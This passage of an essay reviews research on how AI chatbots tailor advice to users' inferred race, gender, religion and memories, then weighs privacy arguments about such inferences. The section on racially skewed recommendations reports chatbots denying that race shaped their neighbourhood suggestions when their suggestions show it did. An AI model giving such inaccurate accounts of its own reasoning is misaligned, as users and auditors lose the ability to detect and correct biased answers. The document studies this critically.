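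Invented cues can exaggerate how much people reveal. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, therefore used conversations that people had really had with chatbots. They took all 8,011 conversations in PRISM and put each one in front of the same set of questions. The questions covered five applications, with 100 to 132 in each:

- whether to seek medical care for a symptom
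- what the user's legal rights are
- whether the user qualifies for an American government benefit
- facts about politically charged subjects such as climate change
- what starting salary to ask for

The right answer didn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the symptoms. For yes/no questions, the team read the model's probability of saying "yes" directly, so it didn't need repeated runs. The team then tested whether that probability differed between groups for each question.

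In some applications, Llama 3 and Qwen3 responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half the questions. Llama 3's medical advice differed between Black and white users on a little under half the questions. Responses to non-binary users differed from responses to men on roughly 10–20% of questions. In some applications, responses also differed by age, religion and region on half the questions or more.

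These figures give the share of questions on which the researchers could detect a difference between groups, not the share of answers that changed. With thousands of conversations behind each question, a shift of one or two percentage points in the probability of "yes" can be detectable. At the threshold they used, about 5% of questions would show a difference by chance. For medicine and law, they had also picked the versions of each question on which the model's answer was least certain and so easiest to change.

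The effects the paper reports are modest. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users, but the largest average gap was just over $400 a year. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor and more likely to get politically conservative answers. Non-white users were mostly more likely to be advised to seek care. The two models tended to favour the same groups on medicine and politics but opposite groups on law, so a stereotype that both had learned can't be the whole explanation.

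In their 2026 study of conversation topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the experiment with three other open models and a second collection of conversations. They recorded the answers instead of the probabilities. Where groups differed significantly, the two furthest apart got different answers to fewer than 1.5 questions in 50 on average, and to 2.5 at most. The largest salary gap was $571. These results are closer to those of Kearney and colleagues than the two abstracts suggest, since both studies found many small differences.

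Answers varied far more between individual conversations than between groups of users. The recommended salary could vary by as much as $20,000, and the share of "yes" answers by as much as 50 percentage points, depending on which conversation came first. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor. For Qwen 3.6, whether that conversation was about job hunting or travel predicted the suggested salary better than the user's age or gender did.

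So the woman's year of spreadsheets and recipes could well change the advice she gets, though perhaps not because the assistant has guessed anything about her. The group differences could still be harmful. If Muslims and Christians tend to ask about different things, they may get different advice even from a model that hasn't inferred anyone's religion, and removing every guess about religion would not fix that.

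### Racially skewed recommendations, and models that deny them

A model's recommendations can vary more than its yes-or-no answers. Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots from 2024, asking which universities to consider or which neighbourhoods to live in. Some requests gave no hint of race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), used dialect, or mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The team looked up the racial make-up of every place the chatbots suggested.

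When users stated their race, the chatbots suggested places where many more people shared it, unless the users were white. Mentioning something associated with a race had a smaller effect in the same direction. Dialect alone had little or no effect on which places the chatbots suggested, but it did affect how they described them. Although users of every race had listed the same transport needs, the chatbots emphasized buses and subways to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users.

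The researchers then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots suggested to Black users.

| Chatbot | No hint of race | Hint given, chatbot denied using race | Hint given, chatbot admitted using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
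| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

If the denials had been true, the middle column would match the first. The chatbots admitted using race mainly when the user had stated it. When the user had only hinted at it, they admitted it at most 7.7% of the time. Kantharuban and colleagues write that denials went with biased recommendations for non-white users in every model. That is a little too strong, since GPT-4o Mini's university suggestions for Black users were no more skewed after a denial than with no hint (11.2% in both cases).

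A model's denial that its guess about a user changed its answer may be true in a particular case, even where such denials are usually false, but one conversation isn't enough to check. The model doesn't have the answer it would have given somebody else, so when a user asks why it chose certain neighbourhoods, it writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far. *From Constitutions to Control* has its grader ignore the reasons given in an answer, because an answer argued purely on the merits can still be far from the one another user would have received.

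### OpenAI's study of names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind on real chat requests. Earlier researchers on bias had mostly tested whether AI treats third parties fairly, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks. Eloundou and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT treats its own users fairly, which they called first-person fairness. They took 1.1 million opening messages from subscribers and generated new answers while varying the user's first name, using names typical of women or men and of four racial groups.

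GPT-4o then compared the answers. In the gender test, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. In early trials, the researchers told it which answer went to whom, and it labelled almost every difference as harmful. They got more sensible ratings when they hid that information.

They also had to correct for chance. Suppose ChatGPT suggests teaching projects with probability p to users with female names and probability q to users with male names, and engineering projects otherwise. A random pair of answers, one for each name, fits the stereotype with probability p(1 − q) and reverses it with probability q(1 − p). If p and q are both 0.5, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype even though the name has no effect. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves p − q, which is zero when the name has no effect.

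On randomly chosen English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was highest for stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Answer quality didn't differ measurably by gender or race. Reinforcement learning reduced the bias by a factor of roughly three to twelve. Bias was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the instructions users can write about themselves.

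OpenAI was examining its own products and used its own model as the judge. Human raters agreed closely with that judge on gender (a correlation of 0.86) but much less on stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34). The rates also cover only harmful stereotypes, so a user's name could change which good novel the model recommended without affecting the score. And a first name is weak evidence of the religion or politics that would matter to the woman with the job offer.

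### Newer models hold back on some questions

All the models in that study are now obsolete. In a small, informal set of tests in 2026, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 could guess a great deal about users while giving them nearly the same serious advice. In one test, an invented user chatted about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini later put the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, a roughly tenfold gap, but it had advised them to ask for $147,500 and $145,000, a 2% gap. Claude showed much the same pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure for income.

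Recommendations that depended on taste, however, did vary with the user's writing style. Bubbly book requests with an emoji tended to get romances, while blunt ones got more science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasized safety and wellness more for users who wrote in a feminine style, and adventure and nightlife more for those who wrote in a masculine style.

These tests used only a handful of invented users and didn't compare the differences with run-to-run variation. The models estimated income only after giving the salary advice, so they may not have formed an estimate until someone asked for one. A sensible adviser would also ignore family money when naming the going rate for a job. In the book test, an emoji conveys a light mood as well as a gender, and someone in a light mood may want a lighter book.

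Still, the pattern is plausible. Developers have had more reason to train models not to vary salaries by gender, because that looks like discrimination, whereas varying novels by gender looks like personalisation. On this evidence, the woman's question falls between the two. It is a serious decision about her career, but the answer depends on what she cares about, and a model might rely on a guess there.

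### When the cue sits in memory

Memory keeps cues about a user available across conversations. If an assistant has stored that a user is Muslim, that fact can carry over into later conversations that have nothing to do with religion.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with and without a user profile in memory. The questions were about other people. One asked how Kevin would most likely feel about an unexpected promotion, and the user's circumstances had no bearing on the answer. Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91% to 80% with a privileged user's profile and to 77% with a disadvantaged user's.

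Most of the damage came from having a profile at all, though the paper emphasizes the gap between those two users. The test had 33 questions, so Claude's gap of about three points is less than one question. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was closer to two questions. In their written reasoning, most of the models applied the user's details to questions about somebody else.

Trivial memories can do this too. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks what to buy for a moody cat and has a stored preference for a lively home full of guests. The stored preference sharply raised the probability of words about company and gatherings, which the model would otherwise hardly ever have used. The paper attributes this to a general tendency of language models to reuse whatever text is in their context, so it can happen without any stereotype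 about the user.

A developer can apply the counterfactual pair to one memory at a time. *ConMem* (2026) compares an answer written with a given memory to one written without it, and uses a language model to judge whether the memory changed the answer. It classifies any change as useful, unnecessary or risky, for instance because the answer invades the user's privacy or generalises too far from something the user once said. Applied to the woman's account, this audit would show whether a stored line about her father's prayers affects her career advice, and whether that effect is helpful.

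### Why the audits disagree

Two much larger studies from 2026 suggest that many of these results depend on which cue the researchers chose. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected over 10 million answers from seven models, using names, explicit statements and past conversations as cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They reused the medical, salary and legal questions from Kearney and colleagues. They signalled race and gender through a name in memory, an explicit note in memory ("User is a Black male") or past conversations, and also used dialect to signal race.

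Tonneau and colleagues recorded how far each cue moved the answer to each question. When they kept the type of cue and switched the user from Black to white, the pattern of changes stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). When they kept the race and switched the type of cue, the correlation dropped to 0.66. How the prompt signalled race therefore mattered more than which race it signalled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with one cue and white users with another. The results for gender were just as unstable.

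They found two reasons for this. The first is that the model rarely infers race from some cues. Asked to name the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of the explicit notes about Black users, but for only 9–36% of the names, 10% of the messages in dialect, and under 2% of the past conversations. So when a test with names finds no effect, the results don't show whether the model guessed the user's race without letting it change the answer, or never guessed at all.

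The second is that cues affect answers even when the model makes no guess about the user. One of the open models, OLMo 2, never labelled a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models'. Across all three models, the prompt's readability predicted the answers for every task. This is the weak point in Jin and colleagues' method, which assumes that when the prompt's meaning is held constant, a cue can affect the answer only through the inferred background.

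Guesses did seem to affect some answers. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 between users it guessed were Black and users it guessed were white. That difference is a little over 1% of a $100,000 salary, close to what the informal tests found. The race that the researchers had signalled made no significant difference once they accounted for the model's guess. The model's medical and legal answers showed no such effect. The researchers tested the model through OpenAI's API, so ChatGPT, with its own instructions and a real user's memories, may behave differently.

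Studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Kearney and colleagues counted questions with any detectable difference and got figures above half, whereas OpenAI counted harmful stereotypes in everyday chats and got less than one in a thousand, so both can be right. The type of cue also explains some of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit statements produce larger differences between groups than subtle cues do, so studies that write "I am a woman" into the prompt will tend to find more bias than most users would encounter. The kind of task probably matters too, because a story or a list of films can vary in many more ways than a yes or a no.

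Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing with several cues that real users produce and reporting the results for each one separately. For the woman with the job offer, a developer might run her question separately with the line about Friday prayers, with a typically Muslim name, and with "User is Muslim" stored in memory. If only the stored note changes the advice, the developer should look at what the assistant stores in memory. If the line about prayers changes it and the note doesn't, the assistant is probably responding to her father's routine, not to an inference about her faith.

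## Deciding which requests should be tailored

An audit might show that a stored note about the woman's religion changes the answers she gets, but it couldn't show whether the change is a fault. She might be glad if the note kept pork out of her dinner suggestions, and angry if it lowered the salary the assistant told her to ask for. A builder has to decide which requests should get a tailored answer, and it makes sense to start with what users say they want.

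The best evidence comes from *Personalization Double Binds*, for which Wang and colleagues ran two studies in April and May 2025. They surveyed people about the tailoring they want and collected the answers people got from their own chatbots. All participants were in the United States, and each study had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

### What people say they want

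Each of the 1,200 people in the survey saw 20 requests drawn at random from a set of 60, so about 400 people judged each one. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's list of what people use ChatGPT for. Participants ticked the requests for which they wanted an answer "different from what others might receive", based on information the chatbot already had about them or had inferred. A majority wanted this for only 16 of the 60 requests.

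| Request | Wanted a tailored answer |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner tonight | 66% |
| What to say about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview | 63% |
| Vacation spots for solo travellers | 62% |
| Which haircut to get | 47% |
| Side effects of blood pressure drugs | 43% |
| What to do if a landlord keeps the deposit | 36% |
| Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | 31% |
| How to apply for a green card | 23% |
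| A Python function that calculates a factorial | 21% |

People wanted more tailoring for subjective requests than for objective ones (48% versus 34%), and more for personal matters than for work (45% versus 37%).

The Nobel Prize figure is odd, since the answer is Marie Curie for everyone. Some people may have wanted the answer pitched at their level, but others probably ticked boxes carelessly. If so, some of the ticks for every other request were careless too, and the 21% for Python may include few people who wanted tailored code. The order of the requests is more reliable than the percentages.

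For each request they ticked, participants chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should consider. Black participants wanted it to consider race for 16.7% of all requests, and white participants for 11.1%. Women wanted it to consider gender for 23.0%, and men for 19.9%. So every group wanted race and gender left out of most answers. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, gives the top requests for each group. Women most often wanted gender considered for a summer wedding outfit (56%), and men for what to look for in a long-term partner (44%). Black participants most often wanted race considered for a poem about identity and belonging (36%), and white participants for a haircut (27%).

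The survey's choices were race, gender, age, characteristics such as occupation or communication preferences, and "other". Religion wasn't listed, so the survey provides little evidence about the tailoring that would matter most to the woman with the job offer.

### What their chatbots gave them

In the field study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users turned personalisation on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts, and copied the answers back to the researchers. Seven of the questions matched requests in the survey. Each asked for five suggestions, such as films, haircuts or dating apps.

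Wang and colleagues measured tailoring as the share of a user's suggestions that fell outside the five most common suggestions for that question. For example, if the five most common films each went to 40% of users, the score was 60%. They compared this score with the share of survey respondents who wanted tailoring. By this measure, both chatbots tailored more than people wanted in most categories, but less than they wanted for cuisines and dating apps.

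The finding of too much tailoring is weak because the score measures variety. A chatbot that picked films at random would score close to 100% without tailoring anything. The comparison is also between a share of suggestions and a share of people, so a difference between them means little.

Some of the variety does seem to come from personal accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the field data with answers from the same models accessed without a user account. When asked which companies the user might like, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% in people's accounts. But a chat app may also give its model different instructions, which could change the suggestions regardless of who the user is.

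Low variety is better evidence, because a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same answer can't be tailoring much. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one.

ChatGPT did little better on dating apps. It suggested an app for queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users, and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of 189 Black users. It suggested Grindr, which is mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men. Gemini suggested Grindr to four people, none of them queer men.

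ChatGPT's suggestions here may have had little to do with guesses about sexual orientation. At most 14 of the 60 people it suggested Grindr to were queer, so at least 46 of the other 323 users (14%) got the same suggestion. That is not far below the 18% of queer users who got any queer app. Still, someone reading over a user's shoulder wouldn't know that the suggestion was close to random.

Wang and colleagues think ChatGPT was tailoring at least slightly, because its model never suggested these specialised apps when they queried it without an account. Their Gemini results weaken this argument. Without an account, Gemini suggested queer apps 39% of the time, yet only 8 of 72 queer users (11%) got one in their own accounts. Answers in the app can evidently differ from those of the model queried without an account for reasons unrelated to who the user is.

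#### Differences by race and gender

The researchers also tested whether men and women, or Black and white users, got different suggestions. They used a random-shuffling test like the one for counterfactual pairs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found few differences. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Men got cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. Film suggestions hardly differed by gender, though 37% of people had wanted them to.

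With 200 people in each group, the tests could have missed small differences. But the accounts and their histories were real, so they are better evidence of what users experienced than invented profiles. When the team instead told GPT-4o mini the user's race, as Kantharuban and colleagues had done, the model suggested *Black Panther* to every Black user and to 6% of white users. In the field study, ChatGPT suggested that film to only one of 400 people, half of whom were Black.

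### The double bind

Participants in the survey also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about getting generic answers and about being stereotyped.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Black people and women wanted more tailoring by race or gender, but worried more about what it might produce. Wang and colleagues call this the personalisation double bind, borrowing from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who describes choices in which every option makes a person contribute to their own oppression. If a Black woman turns personalisation on, the chatbot may stereotype her, but if she turns it off, she gets answers designed for somebody else.

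The survey supports this less firmly than the table suggests. Before asking about generic answers, the researchers told participants that internet users tend to be wealthier and "Asian or White", and that default answers might be aimed at them. Black participants had just read, in effect, that the default might not suit them, which could explain part of the 1.4-point gap. The question about stereotypes had no such introduction, and its gap was 2.8 points. Women and men differed by only 0.4 points on generic answers. Group averages also can't show that the same people hold both worries.

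In the field study, the chatbots gave very generic food suggestions and hardly tailored them by race, so generic answers were a bigger problem than stereotyping. Stereotyping could become the bigger problem with a chatbot that tailored more.

The dilemma is also hardest when users can only turn personalisation on or off. The survey gave people that choice and left the chatbot to decide which of their characteristics to use. Someone who can ask for Ethiopian recipes doesn't need to accept a chatbot's guesses about everything else, but she does have to ask, while people whom the default answers suit don't. Wang and colleagues suggest shifting some of that burden by making default answers less Western and less geared to the well-off.

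### Why existing controls don't settle it

Users can't control a feature they don't know about. Of the ChatGPT users, 68% didn't know it had a memory, including 55% of those whose memory already held something. Of the Gemini users, 67% didn't know it could draw on their search history. The memories people shared with the researchers included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children. After looking at their own memories, 23% of users wanted to remove something and 36% thought they might.

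Some people also shared this information for little or no extra money. Of those with something in memory, 21% shared it with the researchers when offered nothing extra, and 44% did when offered 40 cents.

Just after learning about memory, 91% of the ChatGPT users in the study said they would use it, but at the end only 26% chose to keep personalisation on. Wang and colleagues conclude that seeing the feature at work changed people's minds. However, the final question asked whether people wanted instructions for turning it off, and the researchers had told everyone to turn it on for the study, so some people were probably just restoring their old settings.

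Asking the chatbot what information it has about a user doesn't help much either. ChatGPT denied having the names of 39% of the users who had entered them in its settings.

Written instructions might work better, but people found them hard to write. The most common themes in survey respondents' instructions were not tailoring work requests (22%) and tailoring food requests (18%), and both came straight from the question's sample answers. Other instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

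### What stated wishes cannot settle

Even a perfect survey would record only what people expect to like, and they may not like it when they get it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT requests, written with and without their memories. When the models were instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the models were encouraged to use as much personal context as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

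Preferences also varied by model. People tended to prefer Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48% against 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (60% against 31%). The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe ordinary requests.

These results do come from much newer models than those in the field study, which tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both were small, fast models even in early 2025, and ChatGPT has since become able to draw on a user's full conversation history, so the field results are a poor guide to what assistants do now. People's wishes have probably changed less, though in the survey they varied slightly with the chatbot's face. Participants wanted tailoring for 43.5% of requests when the chatbot had a white woman's face and 40.6% when it had a Black woman's.

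People also can't object to tailoring they don't notice. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, had two models build 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. For personal sites, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 77 lines of styling code for older users and 100 for younger ones. For online shops, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an average of 5.5 files for men and 4.3 for women. They then watched 20 people build sites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed tailored content, but nobody mentioned tailored design or code. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT tailored their code, but if it did, they probably missed it. Code is also what people in the survey least wanted tailored.

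Finally, some answers should stay the same however many people want them tailored. When Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with and without personal accounts, they included a multiple-choice question from a college medicine test. Across people's accounts, the chatbots gave all four possible answers. The researchers had chosen questions that the models already answered inconsistently, but the answers varied more with personal accounts than without them.

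### Sorting requests

A builder can use the survey to see where users would welcome tailoring, but should sort requests by what makes an answer good. Three tests cover most cases:

1. If two people in the same circumstances should get the same answer, keep it the same. This covers facts, code and rules about who is eligible for something.
2. If a fact about the user could make the answer unsafe or wrong, ask for it and explain why. If the user doesn't want to say, cover the main possibilities.
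3. If the answer depends on taste or values, vary it according to what the user has said. If she has said nothing, offer a range.

Many requests have parts that fall under different tests, as these five examples show.

| Request | Keep the same | Ask about | Vary on the user's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function for a factorial | Quality of the code | Nothing | Amount of explanation |
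| Do I qualify for food stamps? | The rules and how they apply | Income, household size and anything else the rules require | Level of detail |
| What can I take for nausea? | Signs that someone needs a doctor | Pregnancy, age, other medicines | Interest in natural remedies |
| What should I make for dinner? | Food safety | Allergies | Cuisine, diet, effort |
| Should I take a job 500 miles from my father? | Facts about pay and the cost of care | How much help he needs | Weight of career against family |

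To tell a user whether she qualifies for food stamps, the assistant needs her income but not her gender. In laboratory tests by Weeber and colleagues, models told non-binary users more often than men that they could receive government benefits, and that difference would count as an error here. When users ask about nausea, an assistant that guessed from a user's name whether she might be pregnant would miss some of the people who most need a warning about pregnancy. The assistant can instead ask, which takes a moment, or give everyone the warning, which is even quicker.

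This procedure requires the most from the user when she asks about dinner, because she has to state her tastes. If the assistant's five default suggestions ranged well beyond Italian and Mexican, more people would find something they liked without the assistant guessing anyone's background.

When answering the job question, the assistant can use the father's Friday prayers as a fact about him, but it should ask his daughter how much family duty matters to her.

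Models may not sort requests this way on their own. When Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request, human annotators picked about 20% and models picked 40–60%. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a request for a basic definition. After further training on the human judgments, it treated creativity as irrelevant to a factual answer. The annotators were judging on behalf of other people, but the results suggest that developers can train a model to tailor its answers to fewer facts about the user.

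A builder also has to decide which later requests a user's stated preference should affect. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of AI companions had deliberately started a new conversation to keep an earlier personal problem out of it. This user wanted the companion to ask before using its memories, while another cared more about being able to correct them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalised assistants, counts it as a failure if a model keeps returning to a preference the user is tired of or raises something private in the wrong setting. Applying a preference only to the kind of task for which the user gave it is safer. If the woman once asked for halal recipes, the assistant can use that when suggesting meals and leave it out of her career advice.

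## Whether tailoring to an inferred identity is a wrong in itself

Suppose the woman with the job offer is a devout Muslim but has never told the assistant. She mentions driving her father to Friday prayers and asks whether to take the job. The assistant correctly guesses her faith but doesn't mention it. Its answer opens with ways to build a career near her father and leaves out the advice on residential care that most users would get. She likes the answer and turns the job down. The assistant doesn't store the guess, and nobody else learns of it.

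If guessing a user's religion is wrong only because guesses are often mistaken, leak out or lead to bad advice, this guess was fine. But if guessing is wrong in itself, she still has a complaint. Nobody can blame software, so her complaint would be against the company that built the assistant to work this way. She might object that the assistant worked out her religion, used it to shape the answer, or didn't tell her it had done so. Most of the philosophical arguments address only one of these objections.

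### Whether she gave up her privacy by mentioning the prayers

One influential view implies that inferring a user's identity does not wrong her if she supplied the evidence herself. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson held that someone who leaves a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it, even by accident, has waived her right that they not look at it. The same reasoning would let the visitors conclude whatever they can from the picture.

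Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that people can only waive a right on purpose. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car hasn't given the car away. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. She meant to publish her genetic code but not her illness, so a researcher who takes the diagnosis to the newspapers violates her right to privacy. They also accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set about deducing the illness from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody.

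Holmes is uncomfortably close to the assistant, but Rumbold and Wilson limit the duty in three ways:

- People can't help drawing some conclusions. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one taste of his cooking may settle whether he did.
- The duty covers only what there is reason to think the person wants kept private. They would let researchers look for flu in people's tweets, but not for suicidal thoughts.
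- Other considerations can justify infringing the right. Someone who works out that his sister has lost her job may tell the family so that they can support her.

The first limit excuses much of what happens inside a model, because its activations may encode some information about the woman's religion whether or not anyone wanted them to. But the company can't use that excuse for leaving out the advice on residential care.

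The second limit makes her case hard to judge. She mentioned the prayers unprompted, so she may not mind the assistant knowing. But many people keep their religion to themselves, and Rumbold and Wilson think a reasonable guess about someone's wishes must account for minority norms. A photograph of a woman with her hair down may seem harmless in an English village but be a serious matter to an Orthodox Jew. A Muslim in a hostile town may likewise have reasons to be discreet that a developer wouldn't think of.

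#### Mainz's reply

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the "Inference Principle", which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck mostly vote Republican. From this he learns how Jones probably votes, which Jones wanted to keep from him. Mainz thinks this does not violate Jones's right to privacy, because Jones volunteered the facts about the truck and Tim inferred the rest from public data.

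He also thinks Rumbold and Wilson ask too much. If Tim already knows about the correlation and knows he couldn't stop himself drawing the conclusion, then on their view he should look away when Jones drives home and cover his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck.

However, Mainz's main argument has a gap. He reasons that legitimate steps from a legitimate starting point can't produce an illegitimate result. But one of those steps is the inference itself, which Rumbold and Wilson deny is always legitimate. Mainz adds that someone who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it. But the woman's faith doesn't follow from her father's prayers, which only make it likely. Even when one thing certainly follows from another, permission for the first doesn't usually extend to the second. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a neighbour who has the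 key to a garden so that he can water the flowers. The key also gives him access to the swimming pool, but the owner hasn't given him permission to swim.

The argument about Tim's ears applies better to people than to companies. Tim would have to give up ordinary conversation to protect Jones's secret, but a company can at least try to keep guesses about religion out of an assistant's answers without restricting anyone's freedom of thought.

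Even if Mainz is right, his defence is narrower than it may seem. He suggests that his principle wouldn't cover someone who obtained the original facts by deception, asking harmless-sounding questions because they knew what the answers would reveal. It therefore wouldn't cover an assistant that asked the woman about her weekends to work out her faith. Mainz also accepts that companies have gathered much of their data illegitimately, and that they may wrong people by how they use an inference. So his principle covers the guess about her religion but doesn't settle whether the company should have acted on it.

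### Guesses that rest on statistics or on other people

A guess from a cue is only probable. For example, most people who drive a parent to Friday prayers are Muslim, so a woman who drives hers is probably Muslim. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues that even a probable inference like this can invade someone's privacy. He asks why it is wrong to look into somebody's safe with an X-ray machine, and then whether the same reason applies to a confident prediction of what the safe contains.

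One reason he gives is that people may abuse what they find. An employer who is 95% sure that an applicant is Muslim can turn her away as easily as one who has seen her at the mosque. But this shows only that guessing is as bad as observing in this respect, and how bad that is depends on the risk of abuse. An assistant that discards its guess when the conversation ends creates little risk, much less than one that keeps it on file.

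The other reason concerns relationships. Munch builds on the philosopher James Rachels's remark that a fact about us is somebody's business if our relationship with them entitles them to know it, as our health is our doctor's business. By that standard, the woman's religion might be an adviser's business when she asks what to do about her father, but not when she wants help with a spreadsheet.

#### Trying to find out

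Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, proposes that people violate privacy rights by trying to find things out, whether or not they succeed. In one of his cases, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. On his view, she has still violated Linda's right. If so, a company that set out to discover the woman's religion couldn't defend itself by pointing out that it got the answer wrong. Mainz, by contrast, finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could violate her privacy.

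Munch's proposal also separates two ways of building an assistant that can lead to the same guess. A developer who has a program read each user's history and fill in a field for religion is trying to find out the user's religion. When a model's activations shift at the words "Friday prayers", it isn't obvious that anyone is trying to find out anything. A developer who trains a model to please people, knowing that it will probably learn to use whatever it can pick up about them, falls in between. Munch compares people who carelessly do what a snoop would do, such as a man who idly points an X-ray machine at a neighbour's wall, to people who kill through negligence. On his account, the developer in the intermediate case might be guilty of this kind of carelessness.

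#### What relatives and friends reveal

Suppose the woman never mentioned the prayers, and the assistant guessed because her brother uses it too and wrote about the family's mosque. She shared nothing, so she can't have waived any right. Mainz compares this with Facebook inferring a person's politics from what her friends post, and denies that the inference violates her rights. People constantly draw conclusions about one another from the company they keep. If Facebook got her name from a friend's phone without her consent, he would place any wrong in how it got the name.

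Her brother probably did nothing wrong either. Munch and Mainz argue in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that it is unfair to hold people to a duty when they can't find out what would breach it. What listeners can infer depends on what else they know and how clever they are, and a speaker usually can't tell. So people who talk about themselves seldom violate anyone else's privacy, even if a listener learns something about a relative.

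The same reasoning counts against Mainz's earlier paper. If speakers can't foresee what others will infer, it is also unfair to treat them as having agreed to those inferences. Munch and Mainz conclude that sharing a fact about yourself doesn't waive any right you may have against further inferences, though they take no position on whether people have such rights.

They make an exception to the speaker's excuse when everyone knows what the information reveals. A man who publishes his genetic test results knows he is also publishing his identical twin's. It seems fair to extend this exception to the woman's own privacy. Hardly anyone would be surprised if a listener took her remark about Friday prayers to mean that her family was Muslim, so she arguably accepted that inference. But she didn't accept a guess that a model pieced together from a year of recipes and turns of phrase, because people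 are only slightly better than chance at telling what their messages reveal. On this view, she has less to complain about when the cue is obvious than when it is subtle.

### Whether the guess fits the setting

In *Privacy in Context* (2009), Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of its setting, a standard she calls contextual integrity. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, these norms depend on the kind of information, the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person it concerns, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient may tell her doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information has gone to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms.

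The assistant's guess passes part of this test, because the recipient is advising the woman on a decision to which her faith is relevant, and the information stays within that conversation. But she never sent that information. Munch and Mainz note that many norms about information let people decide for themselves whom to tell. If such a norm governs religion, the company breached it by having the assistant infer what she hadn't chosen to say, even though it would have been proper for her to say it.

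It is hard to tell whether such a norm applies, because people haven't had long to develop norms for AI assistants, and the closest human roles have different norms. Friends are expected to notice things, a doctor would normally ask, and a reference librarian would find the books without wondering about the reader. Nissenbaum's test is more useful once the guess is shared outside the conversation. A friend, doctor or librarian would not be entitled to sell the woman's religion to an advertiser, so the company can't justify selling it by comparing its assistant to any of them.

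### Whether a belief can wrong her

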